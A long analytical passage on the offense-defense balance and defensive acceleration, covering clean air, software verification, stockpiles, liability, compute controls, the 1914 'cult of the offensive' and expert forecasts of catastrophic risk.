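A civilization that doesn't want anyone to hold such keys can try to make attacks fail instead. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that could end civilization, and to speed up technologies that protect against nature or other technologies. The order of inventions can matter as much as the inventions themselves, since a vaccine is far more useful the year before a pathogen appears than the year after. But the principle doesn't specify who should hold the protective technology, so a world government could follow it as easily as a charity could.

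Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. He makes this case in *d/acc* (2025), which develops ideas he first published in 2023. His program, defensive acceleration, covers disease, physical infrastructure, computer security and what he calls info defense, meaning tools against scams and falsehoods. In info defense, people may not agree on who the attacker is.

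Buterin wants defense to be decentralized as well as strong, because he thinks central authorities are often a source of danger. He gives examples from COVID-19. Governments funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic (its origin is still disputed), the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a political backlash that could last for decades. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries from the safety rules they pass, and he considers militaries the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

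He also doesn't think decentralization is safe without defense. Where attacking is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or until someone takes permanent power by offering protection. If he is right, free societies need defense to be easy, and the program has to make it easy before anyone can rely on decentralization. He has since proposed that governments require technology to spread more widely, so that no company or state gets too far ahead. That would limit any one actor's power, but if the technology can also serve as a weapon, more actors would be able to attack.

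In an interview summarized by Wiblin, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange calls defensive acceleration the most robust of three ways to deal with biological threats from AI. Of the other two, he considers controls on access useful but insufficient, and he expects the safety limits built into AI models to fail eventually. But he doesn't think the defensive acceleration program is ready, and in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* he asks for a more specific strategy.

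### Clean air and respirators

According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless engineered variants. It estimates that making one might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions every year. If the attacker spends $300,000 and the defender $3 billion, the defender spends 10,000 times as much. A vaccine against one pathogen may also lead the attacker to switch to another. For this reason, *countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity* warns against narrow countermeasures and favors broad ones. A commenter there suggests air filters, protective equipment and shelters, which work even when no one knows which pathogen to expect.

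Clean air protects people by reducing the dose they inhale. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person who shares a room with someone infectious has an infection risk of

1 − e^(−d/c)

where d is the average number of infectious doses the person would inhale in the room as it is, and c is the factor by which ventilation and filters multiply the supply of clean air. The table compares a brief meeting (d = 0.2) with a long one near a very infectious person (d = 3).

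| Clean air supply | Risk in the brief meeting | Risk in the long meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18% | 95% |
| 2 times | 10% | 78% |
| 5 times | 4% | 45% |
| 10 times | 2% | 26% |

Five times as much clean air prevents nearly four fifths of infections in the brief meeting but only about half in the long one. A respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters air, is therefore most useful in the long meeting. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted respirator cuts the inhaled dose tenfold. Combined with five times as much clean air, it would cut the dose fiftyfold and reduce the risk in the long meeting to 6 percent.

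Measured effects in real buildings are smaller than the model predicts. In late 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 169 elementary schools in Georgia and found 39 percent fewer COVID-19 cases in those that had improved their ventilation. Schools that also added filters had 48 percent fewer. These schools may have been more careful in other ways, so cleaner air may account for only part of the difference. Children also catch diseases at home and on the bus, where school ventilation can't protect them.

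Suppose a disease has a reproduction number R of 3, four fifths of its spread happens in shared rooms, and cleaner air prevents 78 percent of infections there. If every building has cleaner air, R falls to about 1.1, slightly above the threshold of 1 below which an outbreak shrinks. If only half of them do, R falls to about 2.1. Cleaner air in every building can therefore provide most of the needed reduction, but people still need respirators, tests or a few days at home to bring R below 1.

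Buterin's illustration has the same structure. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. This ends the outbreak within two months because widespread filters have already slowed it. Even if the 60 percent never caught the disease or passed it on, the outbreak would keep growing unless filters had first brought R below 2.5. For a disease with an initial R of 10, the filters alone would have to block three quarters of transmission.

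When Buterin reviewed the program's progress in January 2025, recognition that indoor air matters was growing, but air-cleaning equipment was still far from widely installed. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but owners don't have to follow it unless a government adopts it.

The best argument on cost is that clean air, unlike a missile interceptor, can pay for itself without an attack, because it reduces ordinary illness every winter. Buterin observes that tools that help people survive, such as solar panels and batteries, often help them thrive as well. Suppose clean air costs $50 per person per year, or $15 billion in a country of 300 million people. If it prevents one day of ordinary illness per person each year, worth $100, it saves $30 billion, twice its cost.

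### Software with fewer flaws

Testing a program can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In the ten-flaw model, an attacker expects to have 2.5 zero-days when both sides search with an effort of 5. If verification has removed eight flaws beforehand, both sides find the remaining two, the defender repairs them, and the attacker expects to have none.

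In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 9,000 lines of code. At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $4 million, or $460 a line. Verifying a large operating system with 30 million lines would cost about $14 billion at that rate, and probably more, because the parts of a large system interact in more ways. Buterin expects better tools to make verification much more practical, and AI that could write proofs might lower the cost greatly. A proof written by AI would also be easier to trust than most AI output, because a small, simple program can check it.

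People have so far mostly verified small components that many programs share. Firefox and Chrome both use verified code for some of their encryption, so hundreds of millions of people benefit from the proofs. This form of decentralized defense is unusually cheap because copying a verified component costs almost nothing.

A verified part can also keep an attack on the parts around it from spreading. In a 2015 test for a US defense research program, attackers who already controlled the camera software of an unmanned helicopter failed to reach its flight controls. seL4 kept the two separate, so the camera's remaining flaws couldn't bring down the helicopter. Containing attacks this way is probably the best use of verification for a defender who lacks the resources to verify everything.

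A proof that software is correct covers only what the specification states, and it assumes that the hardware and the unverified code nearby behave as expected. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the connections to ordinary software, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Verification also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

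*the dual use gap* points out that even leading AI companies depend on ordinary software packages and developers' computers. It welcomes OpenAI's plan to give defenders AI tools but asks who counts as "us" when a company promises to defend us. Its concern is that attacks will improve faster than anyone can distribute defenses to everybody.

### Local stockpiles

Stockpiles reduce the most damage a successful attack can do by keeping a society running afterward. Buterin thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. A severe pandemic could also kill many people who never caught the disease if the workers who supply power, water and food stayed home.

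Respirators for those workers would be fairly cheap. If a country has 30 million such workers, and a reusable respirator with spare filters costs $50 and lasts ten years, equipping them all costs $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year. That is more than the expected loss from the running example's attacks if each success did $1 billion of damage, but it is far less than the damage from a pandemic that could stop the food supply.

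Storing supplies locally costs more than storing them centrally if attacks are local. Suppose an attack hits one of ten regions, and a region that is hit needs a million respirators. A central store needs one million, while local stores need ten million between them. But a pandemic hits every region, so both systems need ten million, and the local stores already have them in place.

A central store can also run down without anyone noticing. Early in 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million certified N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require up to 3.5 billion in a year. Local stores can run down too, but they are unlikely to run down all at once unless they share a budget.

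Food stocks are harder to judge because their value depends on how long the disruption lasts. If shops close for 60 days and households have food for 30, the stock delays hunger by a month without preventing it. It may still be worth having if deliveries resume in that month. Respirators for delivery drivers could shorten the disruption, so the two kinds of stock are worth more together.

### How much coverage is enough?

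If an attack spreads from person to person, a defense can contain it despite a gap in coverage. Imagine 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each. Clean air and other protections hold R, the average number of people each case infects, at 0.8 in 999 towns, but the last town has no protection and an R of 3. An attacker who finds that town infects about 9,400 people there. Suppose one in twenty of them infects someone in another town. These 470 new cases grow to about 2,350 in total before the outbreak dies out, so the attack infects fewer than 12,000 of the 10 million people. If R were 1.1 in the other towns, the same 470 cases would almost certainly start an epidemic that infected about 1.8 million.

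Decentralized defense can turn a threat to civilization into a local disaster, as long as nearly everyone else stays below the threshold. The defender needs a wide margin because the attacker chooses the pathogen and may pick one with a much higher R.

Margins don't help against a pathogen that gets around the defense. Air filters do nothing against a disease that spreads through insects or food. In the running example, the risk stays below 1 percent over a century only if fewer than about one attacker in a million has a way around the filters. Nobody could be confident of that with only one kind of protection, however widely people adopted it.

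If an attack does all its harm at once, defenders get no second chance to stop it. If any one of 1,000 sites can release something fatal to everyone, protecting 999 of them still leaves civilization exposed to an attacker who finds the last one. Voluntary adoption of any protective measure has probably never reached every site.

### Who would pay for it?

Even moderate coverage is hard to get voluntarily. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. The reduction was worthwhile, but 42 percent is well short of the 60 percent in Buterin's scenario, and the masks were less protective than respirators.

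Buterin's favorite example of defense is Switzerland, which has enough shelter space for roughly its whole population. For decades, Swiss law has required owners of new homes to build shelters or help pay for public ones. The shelters are still decentralized in the sense that matters most to him, since no authority can use them to control anyone. An advocate of decentralized defense could accept such rules without accepting surveillance.

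He also proposes encouraging investment in security by making equipment owners liable for the harm if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of such a takeover, which would cost the firm $1 million and everyone else $50 million. Preventing it costs $100,000 a year. Without liability, protection saves the firm an expected $10,000 a year, which is too little to justify buying it. Liability raises the expected saving to $510,000, so the firm would buy protection.

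But a firm can't lose more than it owns. If its assets are $5 million, its expected loss is at most $50,000 a year, and it goes without protection even if the takeover could do $50 billion of harm. Liability therefore works well only for harm that firms can pay for, unless the law also requires insurance or sets minimum standards.

Someone also has to pay to develop the tools. *d/acc* acknowledges that avoiding central control rules out many ways of making money, so open projects often need donations. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which a matching fund gives more to projects with many supporters. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred donations of $1 receives $10,000, while a project with one donation of $100 receives $100.

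He admits that such schemes can become popularity contests, in which applications that people see every day do better than the obscure software those applications depend on. In his latest idea, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the remaining comparisons. This might direct money to neglected maintainers, but it wouldn't get a landlord to install the filters.

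### When protection frees an attacker

The 2026 essay in The Course Correct about Countryland and its neighbors uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the belief that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive inventions. It compares this belief to the "cult of the offensive", the mistaken faith in attack before 1914. The essay argues that people worried about catastrophe now spend too much on technology and too little on the institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and stop them.

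The essay's main example is Countryland's wall, which frees Stateground to release a pathogen. A better defense can backfire in other ways too. If Nationplace makes half its territory somewhat harder to take, an invader may decide to take the whole country, because a small population can't defend all of it equally well. Building up defenses can also alarm a neighbor that already feels exposed. The essay suggests that Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground.

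The best reply is that the wall protects the attacker, Stateground, from the disease but does nothing to stop it from spreading inside Countryland. Suppose Stateground loses 1 unit by launching an attack, gains 10 if Countryland is unprotected, and loses 12 when the disease returns. Suppose also that clean air or a vaccine prevents 90 percent of infections wherever people have it.

| Protection | Gain from the attack | Harm that returns | Net result for Stateground |
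|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | −3 |
| Wall around Countryland | 10 | 2 | +7 |
| Clean air in Countryland | 1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Vaccine in Stateground only | 10 | 1.2 | +7.8 |
| Vaccine in both countries | 1 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Clean air in Countryland protects the victims, so the attack isn't worth making. A secret vaccine in Stateground is as dangerous as the wall, but if both countries have the vaccine, the attack is slightly unprofitable. The example therefore supports Buterin's preference for open vaccine designs that anyone can make. It also suggests that private shelters deserve more suspicion than shared air filters, because a government whose people are safe in shelters has less to fear from starting a catastrophe.

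The reply is weaker while protection is still spreading, since rich countries are likely to have it years before poor ones. It also doesn't refute the essay's main point, that the same technology isn't good in every conflict. But the essay accepts that defensive acceleration can be very promising when people choose the tools carefully. It also accepts that in some conflicts the defender is always the same party, as when one person plans a biological attack. In that case, air filters help protect a city without making it more likely to attack.

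### Buying time

If a good defense eventually arrives, shortening the gap between the weapon and the defense can greatly improve the chance of survival. Suppose that in the running example one successful attack is fatal, and that the weapon appears 20 years before a complete defense. Civilization then has a 14 percent chance of surviving the gap. Shortening the gap to five years, by speeding up the defense or delaying the weapon, raises that chance to 61 percent.

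Buterin accepts that speeding up defense may not be enough if superintelligent AI comes within a few years. If legal liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would apply to every such chip or to none, so no government could exempt its own military. This control is centralized, but it restricts industrial hardware and doesn't require surveillance of people. He regards it as temporary because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

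Bostrom agrees that getting protective technologies first helps, but better timing wouldn't be enough if destruction kept its advantage at technological maturity. If the weapon creates a 10 percent risk each year that civilization will be destroyed, delaying it by 15 years adds those 15 years, but civilization can still expect to last only ten years once the weapon arrives. To survive longer, it would have to stop attackers while they are still preparing or spread out so far that no single attack could reach everyone.

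## Can the balance be estimated for technologies not yet built?

Whether destruction would keep its advantage at technological maturity depends on weapons and defenses that nobody has built. An analyst needs estimates of six quantities to apply the definitions to them.

| Quantity | What people could learn in advance | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The energy and materials an attack needs, and price trends | What countermeasures would cost |
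| Success probability | How often each step works in trials | How defenders will adapt, and which faults their defenses share |
| Number of capable actors | How many people have the skills and equipment now | Whether someone will find a simpler recipe |
| Damage ceiling | Limits set by physics, such as speed and waste heat | How close a real attack would come to those limits |
| Response latency | How long detection, decisions and production take in drills | How fast the attack would grow |
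| Attribution | How well investigators trace staged attacks | How well a real attacker would hide or plant evidence |

Response latency is probably the easiest to estimate, because much of it depends on institutions that already exist. A government can time its own decisions in a drill. The number of capable actors is fairly easy to estimate as long as an attack takes rare skills, since someone can count the people who have them. That count becomes useless if the attack turns out to need only common materials, such as glass, metal and a battery. The success probability is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on choices both sides have yet to make and on rare faults that nobody has noticed.

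### One in a thousand or one in a million?

If the success probability p in the running example were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the chance of a successful attack within a century would fall from almost certain to about 1 percent. If one success is fatal, civilization's expected survival time would rise from ten years to 10,000. So whether offense counts as dominant can depend entirely on which value of p is right.

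A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record of attempted attacks, and even once it is built, it could take decades to learn whether an attempt has a one in 1,000 or a one in a million chance of success. If there are 100 attempts a year, the chance that none succeeds in a given year is 90 percent in the first case and 99.99 percent in the second, so a year without a success is only about 1.1 times as likely in the safer case. It would take about 3,000 attempts, or 30 years, for a record without a success to be 20 times as likely in the safer case. In the more dangerous case, there is a 95 percent chance that an attack will succeed before those 30 years are up.

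### What history shows

Maxwell Tabarrok, the critic of global surveillance, argues that the offense-defense balance has rarely changed much, even during technological revolutions. War deaths per capita varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but he sees almost no long-run trend. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. US military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy, but Tabarrok thinks this is in line with the growing share of the economy that is online. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has a heavy burden of proof.

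Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when offense has the advantage, but longer ones when defense does, as in the First World War. Total deaths can therefore be the same in both cases, for example if there are ten short wars that kill 100,000 people each or two long ones that kill 500,000 each. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, since easy conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. Territory is a better measure of conquest, though states also grow through marriage, purchase and settlement.

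The frequency of war may not reveal the balance either. *Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study of wars and militarized disputes, casts doubt on whether shifts in the balance have an important effect on how often these conflicts occur. If the study is right, a long peace is weak evidence that defense has the advantage.

O'Keefe's second objection is stronger: a brief offensive advantage can be decisive, as it was for the many societies that stronger neighbors conquered or wiped out. A later return to the normal balance does not help the victims. In the running example, five years of attempts bring a 39 percent chance of a successful attack. If that attack is fatal, the five-year advantage is decisive, even though it would hardly affect an average over six centuries.

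Tabarrok suggests that the balance has been stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps attackers also endangers them. O'Keefe answers that a hostile AI might not share human weaknesses. If it no longer needed human labor, it could make the air unbreathable without harming itself. Danger to the attacker also wouldn't deter a person who expects to die in the attack. Tabarrok's explanation therefore fits rival states much better than it fits the apocalyptic residual.

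In a later essay, Tabarrok compares fears about the balance with fears about running out of oil. When the price of oil doubles, a plastics maker doesn't have to pay double, because it can switch to vegetable oil once that is cheaper. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made presidents easier to kill, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. The price of a new attack to the defender is therefore at most

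the smaller of (the harm the attack would do, the cost of the cheapest countermeasure that works)

If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any adequate defense that costs less than the carrier. This argument usefully corrects forecasts in which only the attackers adapt. But one commenter objects that it assumes what needs proving, that countermeasures will stay cheap compared with the new weapons. Another argues that defenders can keep up with gradual changes but may collapse after a sudden one. If the harm is the end of civilization and no countermeasure works in time, the argument sets no useful limit on the loss.

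The second essay also weakens the evidence in the first. If defenders respond to a new weapon by spending more, a shift toward offense will show up in their budgets while deaths stay level. We would then expect stable death rates whether or not the balance had changed.

### Physical limits

Exploratory engineering is Eric Drexler's name for the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. The engineer relies on established science and leaves wide safety margins, so that the conclusion holds even if some details are wrong. In one precedent for the method, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed mathematically in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 54 years before one put a satellite into orbit. His equations did not show when that would happen, what it would cost, or whether anyone would be able to shoot such rockets down.

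A sound design can prove that an attack is possible, and physical laws can rule some attacks out. Neither shows that offense will dominate, because that would also require ruling out every affordable defense, including those nobody has thought of. Physical limits can also be very loose. Freitas's minimum time for self-copying machines to consume all life is either 20 months or 15 hours, depending on one assumption about their efficiency.

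Arguments about conflict between stars rely heavily on physical limits, since little else about a mature civilization is predictable. For example, an attacker's one-kilogram projectile moving at 99 percent of the speed of light would carry as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, or about what the world now uses in eight hours. The Sun gives off enough energy for 700 million such projectiles every second, so a civilization that could capture even a small share of a star's output would have ample energy for such an attack.

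At that speed, a collision with a milligram of dust could release as much energy as 130 tons of TNT. Suppose one such grain would destroy the projectile, and the defender surrounds its star with a shell of dust as wide as the Earth's orbit. If the projectile is a thin sheet with an area of one square meter, the defender needs about 280 trillion tons of dust to put one grain in its path on average. That is roughly one part in 10,000 of the asteroid belt. If the attacker instead shapes the same kilogram into a rod with a tip of one square centimeter, the defender needs more dust than the whole asteroid belt contains. A shield around a single planet would take much less. Still, physics fixes the projectile's energy for a given mass and speed, while the amount of dust needed to stop it changes ten-thousandfold with its shape.

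Distance gives the defender another possible advantage. An attacker ten light-years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and its projectile takes slightly more than ten years to arrive. The target therefore has about 20 years to build things that the attacker couldn't see when it aimed. If the target's industry doubles every two years, it will grow a thousandfold in that time. But a mature civilization that already uses all the matter around its star may have stopped growing, and it would then lack this advantage.

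The attacker's goal matters here as much as it does with nuclear missiles. To capture a distant star, an attacker has to send machines that can slow down, survive and defeat an opponent with the resources of a whole planetary system, so defense seems likely to have the advantage. Destroying a settlement only requires hitting it. Those who expect distance to bring peace therefore have to assume either that attackers want territory or that other settlements would find and punish anyone who destroyed one.

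Technological maturity would also strengthen the May 2026 argument that many independent powers can keep the peace. One objection to that argument was that a power might invent a weapon nobody had prepared for. At full maturity there would be nothing left to invent, so an attacker could surprise its rivals only with hidden stockpiles or an unexpected plan. The objection is strongest before maturity, when some powers are ahead of others.

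### Experiments on precursors

Researchers can also test weaker versions of a future technology, or the separate steps of an attack. This is the only method that might distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance of success from a one-in-a-million chance without millions of trials. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps. If defenders stop each step half the time, the attack succeeds about once in a million attempts. If they stop each step only 30 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250. A hundred trials of each step would usually be enough to distinguish a 30 percent stopping rate from a 50 percent one.

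The inference works only if the steps fail independently. If one attacker in 1,000 can get around all of them, p is at least one in 1,000, and testing each step separately would probably not reveal the workaround. A precursor may also lack the feature that matters most. For example, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and laboratory trials with novices stop well short of making a weapon.

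Even a good experiment helps only if people accept the result. According to reading notes on Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), the German general staff tested its plans in war games before 1914, and Alfred von Schlieffen's own games indicated that France could defeat a German offensive by moving troops by rail, as it did in 1914. Games around 1900 also showed that a small German force could hold off a French attack, which would have made a defensive plan in the west reasonable. In a later game, the staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and gave the German defenders unrealistically few men. The defense failed, which supported the offensive plan the staff already preferred.

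### Why leaders misjudged the balance before 1914

The leaders of 1914 had much better evidence about the offense-defense balance than anyone has for a weapon not yet built. Machine guns, barbed wire and railroads already existed. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) lists four wars that had shown how much these technologies strengthened the defense: the American Civil War, the Russo-Turkish War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. Europeans largely overlooked these lessons, and every major power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

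Some of the mistakes were errors of reasoning. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, thought he could prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch did not account for cover. Suppose one shot in 100 hits a man crossing open ground, one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench, and the crossing takes ten minutes. If each man fires one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men, or 5 percent of their force. At ten shots a minute, they lose more than 900, nearly half their force, while the defenders lose about 150. Faster fire increases the attackers' surplus of bullets tenfold, as Foch calculated, but it also makes their losses ruinous.

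Leaders also misjudged politics. Van Evera describes a German belief that other countries would give in to a powerful state or join it, when they were more likely to unite against it. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Germany's growing strength would persuade Britain to stop defending the balance of power. Anyone who had measured only the weapons would have missed how other countries were likely to respond.

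Other mistakes served the interests of the people who made them. Snyder (2013), in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, argues that organizational interests in autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth often overrode military planners' calculations. In France, for example, politicians wanted shorter military service, and everyone agreed that short-term conscripts were fit only for defense. Officers who wanted to keep a professional army therefore had a reason to insist that France must attack. Today's forecasts about surveillance, missile defense and AI also come largely from people whose budgets or companies depend on the answer.

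Historians no longer agree that Germany misjudged the war. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. If he is right, they attacked despite estimating the balance correctly, which weakens the hope that better estimates will keep the peace. But his argument is about Germany, so it does little to defend Foch's calculation.

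### How people use the technology

Even a forecast that predicted every weapon correctly could misjudge the balance. Biddle (2001) argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* that the balance depends mainly on armies' strategic and tactical choices, and reports that this theory outperforms the usual technology-based theory. According to a review of his later book, *Military Power* (2005), he thinks how armies use their forces matters as much as the size of those forces or the sophistication of their equipment.

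Biddle applied this to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). The tank losses that many observers took as a sign that tanks were obsolete had precedents in earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their initial tanks in a year and a half, while Germany lost 113 percent of its initial tank force in 1943 (counting replacements) and Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find targets, caused about eight casualties per 100 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle argues that adaptation kept this rise modest, as troops spread out and hid and the Russians jammed the signals that guided Ukraine's rockets.

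His casualty figure relies on Ukrainian estimates of Russian losses and dates from August 2023, before both sides began using small attack drones on a much larger scale, so it can't show how much drones have changed the war since. His point about adaptation doesn't depend on that figure. If careful defenders in the running example stop all but one attempt in 1,000, and careless defenders with the same equipment stop all but one in 50, the careful defenders suffer one successful attack every ten years and the careless ones suffer two a year. Someone studying only the equipment couldn't tell which rate to expect.

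### Asking experts

When there is no record, model or experiment to rely on, analysts can ask informed people for probabilities and combine the answers. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and the others superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and cash prizes for persuasion.

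They disagreed even more with outsiders than with each other. Superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Toby Ord's estimates imply that an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is one thirtieth as likely as one from an engineered pathogen, though they cover more than extinction and a slightly different period. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 200.

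By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend, though the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. People who did well on these questions had no consistent view of the long-run risks, so we can't use short-run accuracy to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

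The wording of the question also affects estimates. A commenter on the 2023 announcement noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. A shift of even three orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of one in 1,000 into one in a million.

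*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, while granting that they may be wrong. This is defensible because most of the alternatives are one person's guess. But a policy that makes sense only if one group's estimate is right needs some other justification.

Experts may be more useful when they say what would change their estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts on biology and biosecurity was a 0.3 percent chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over a century, these annual figures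 imply a 26 percent and a 78 percent chance of such an epidemic. Researchers can check whether a model has passed the test, even though nobody can check either estimate directly.

Experiments can bring experts' estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the result of the trial that gave novices a language model in the laboratory. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result and one another's forecasts, participants gave a much narrower range of estimates for the risk of an outbreak, and most lowered theirs slightly. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would double. That forecast is useful for understanding AI's effect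 on biological risk, but a doubling is small when the verdict depends on a thousandfold difference in p.
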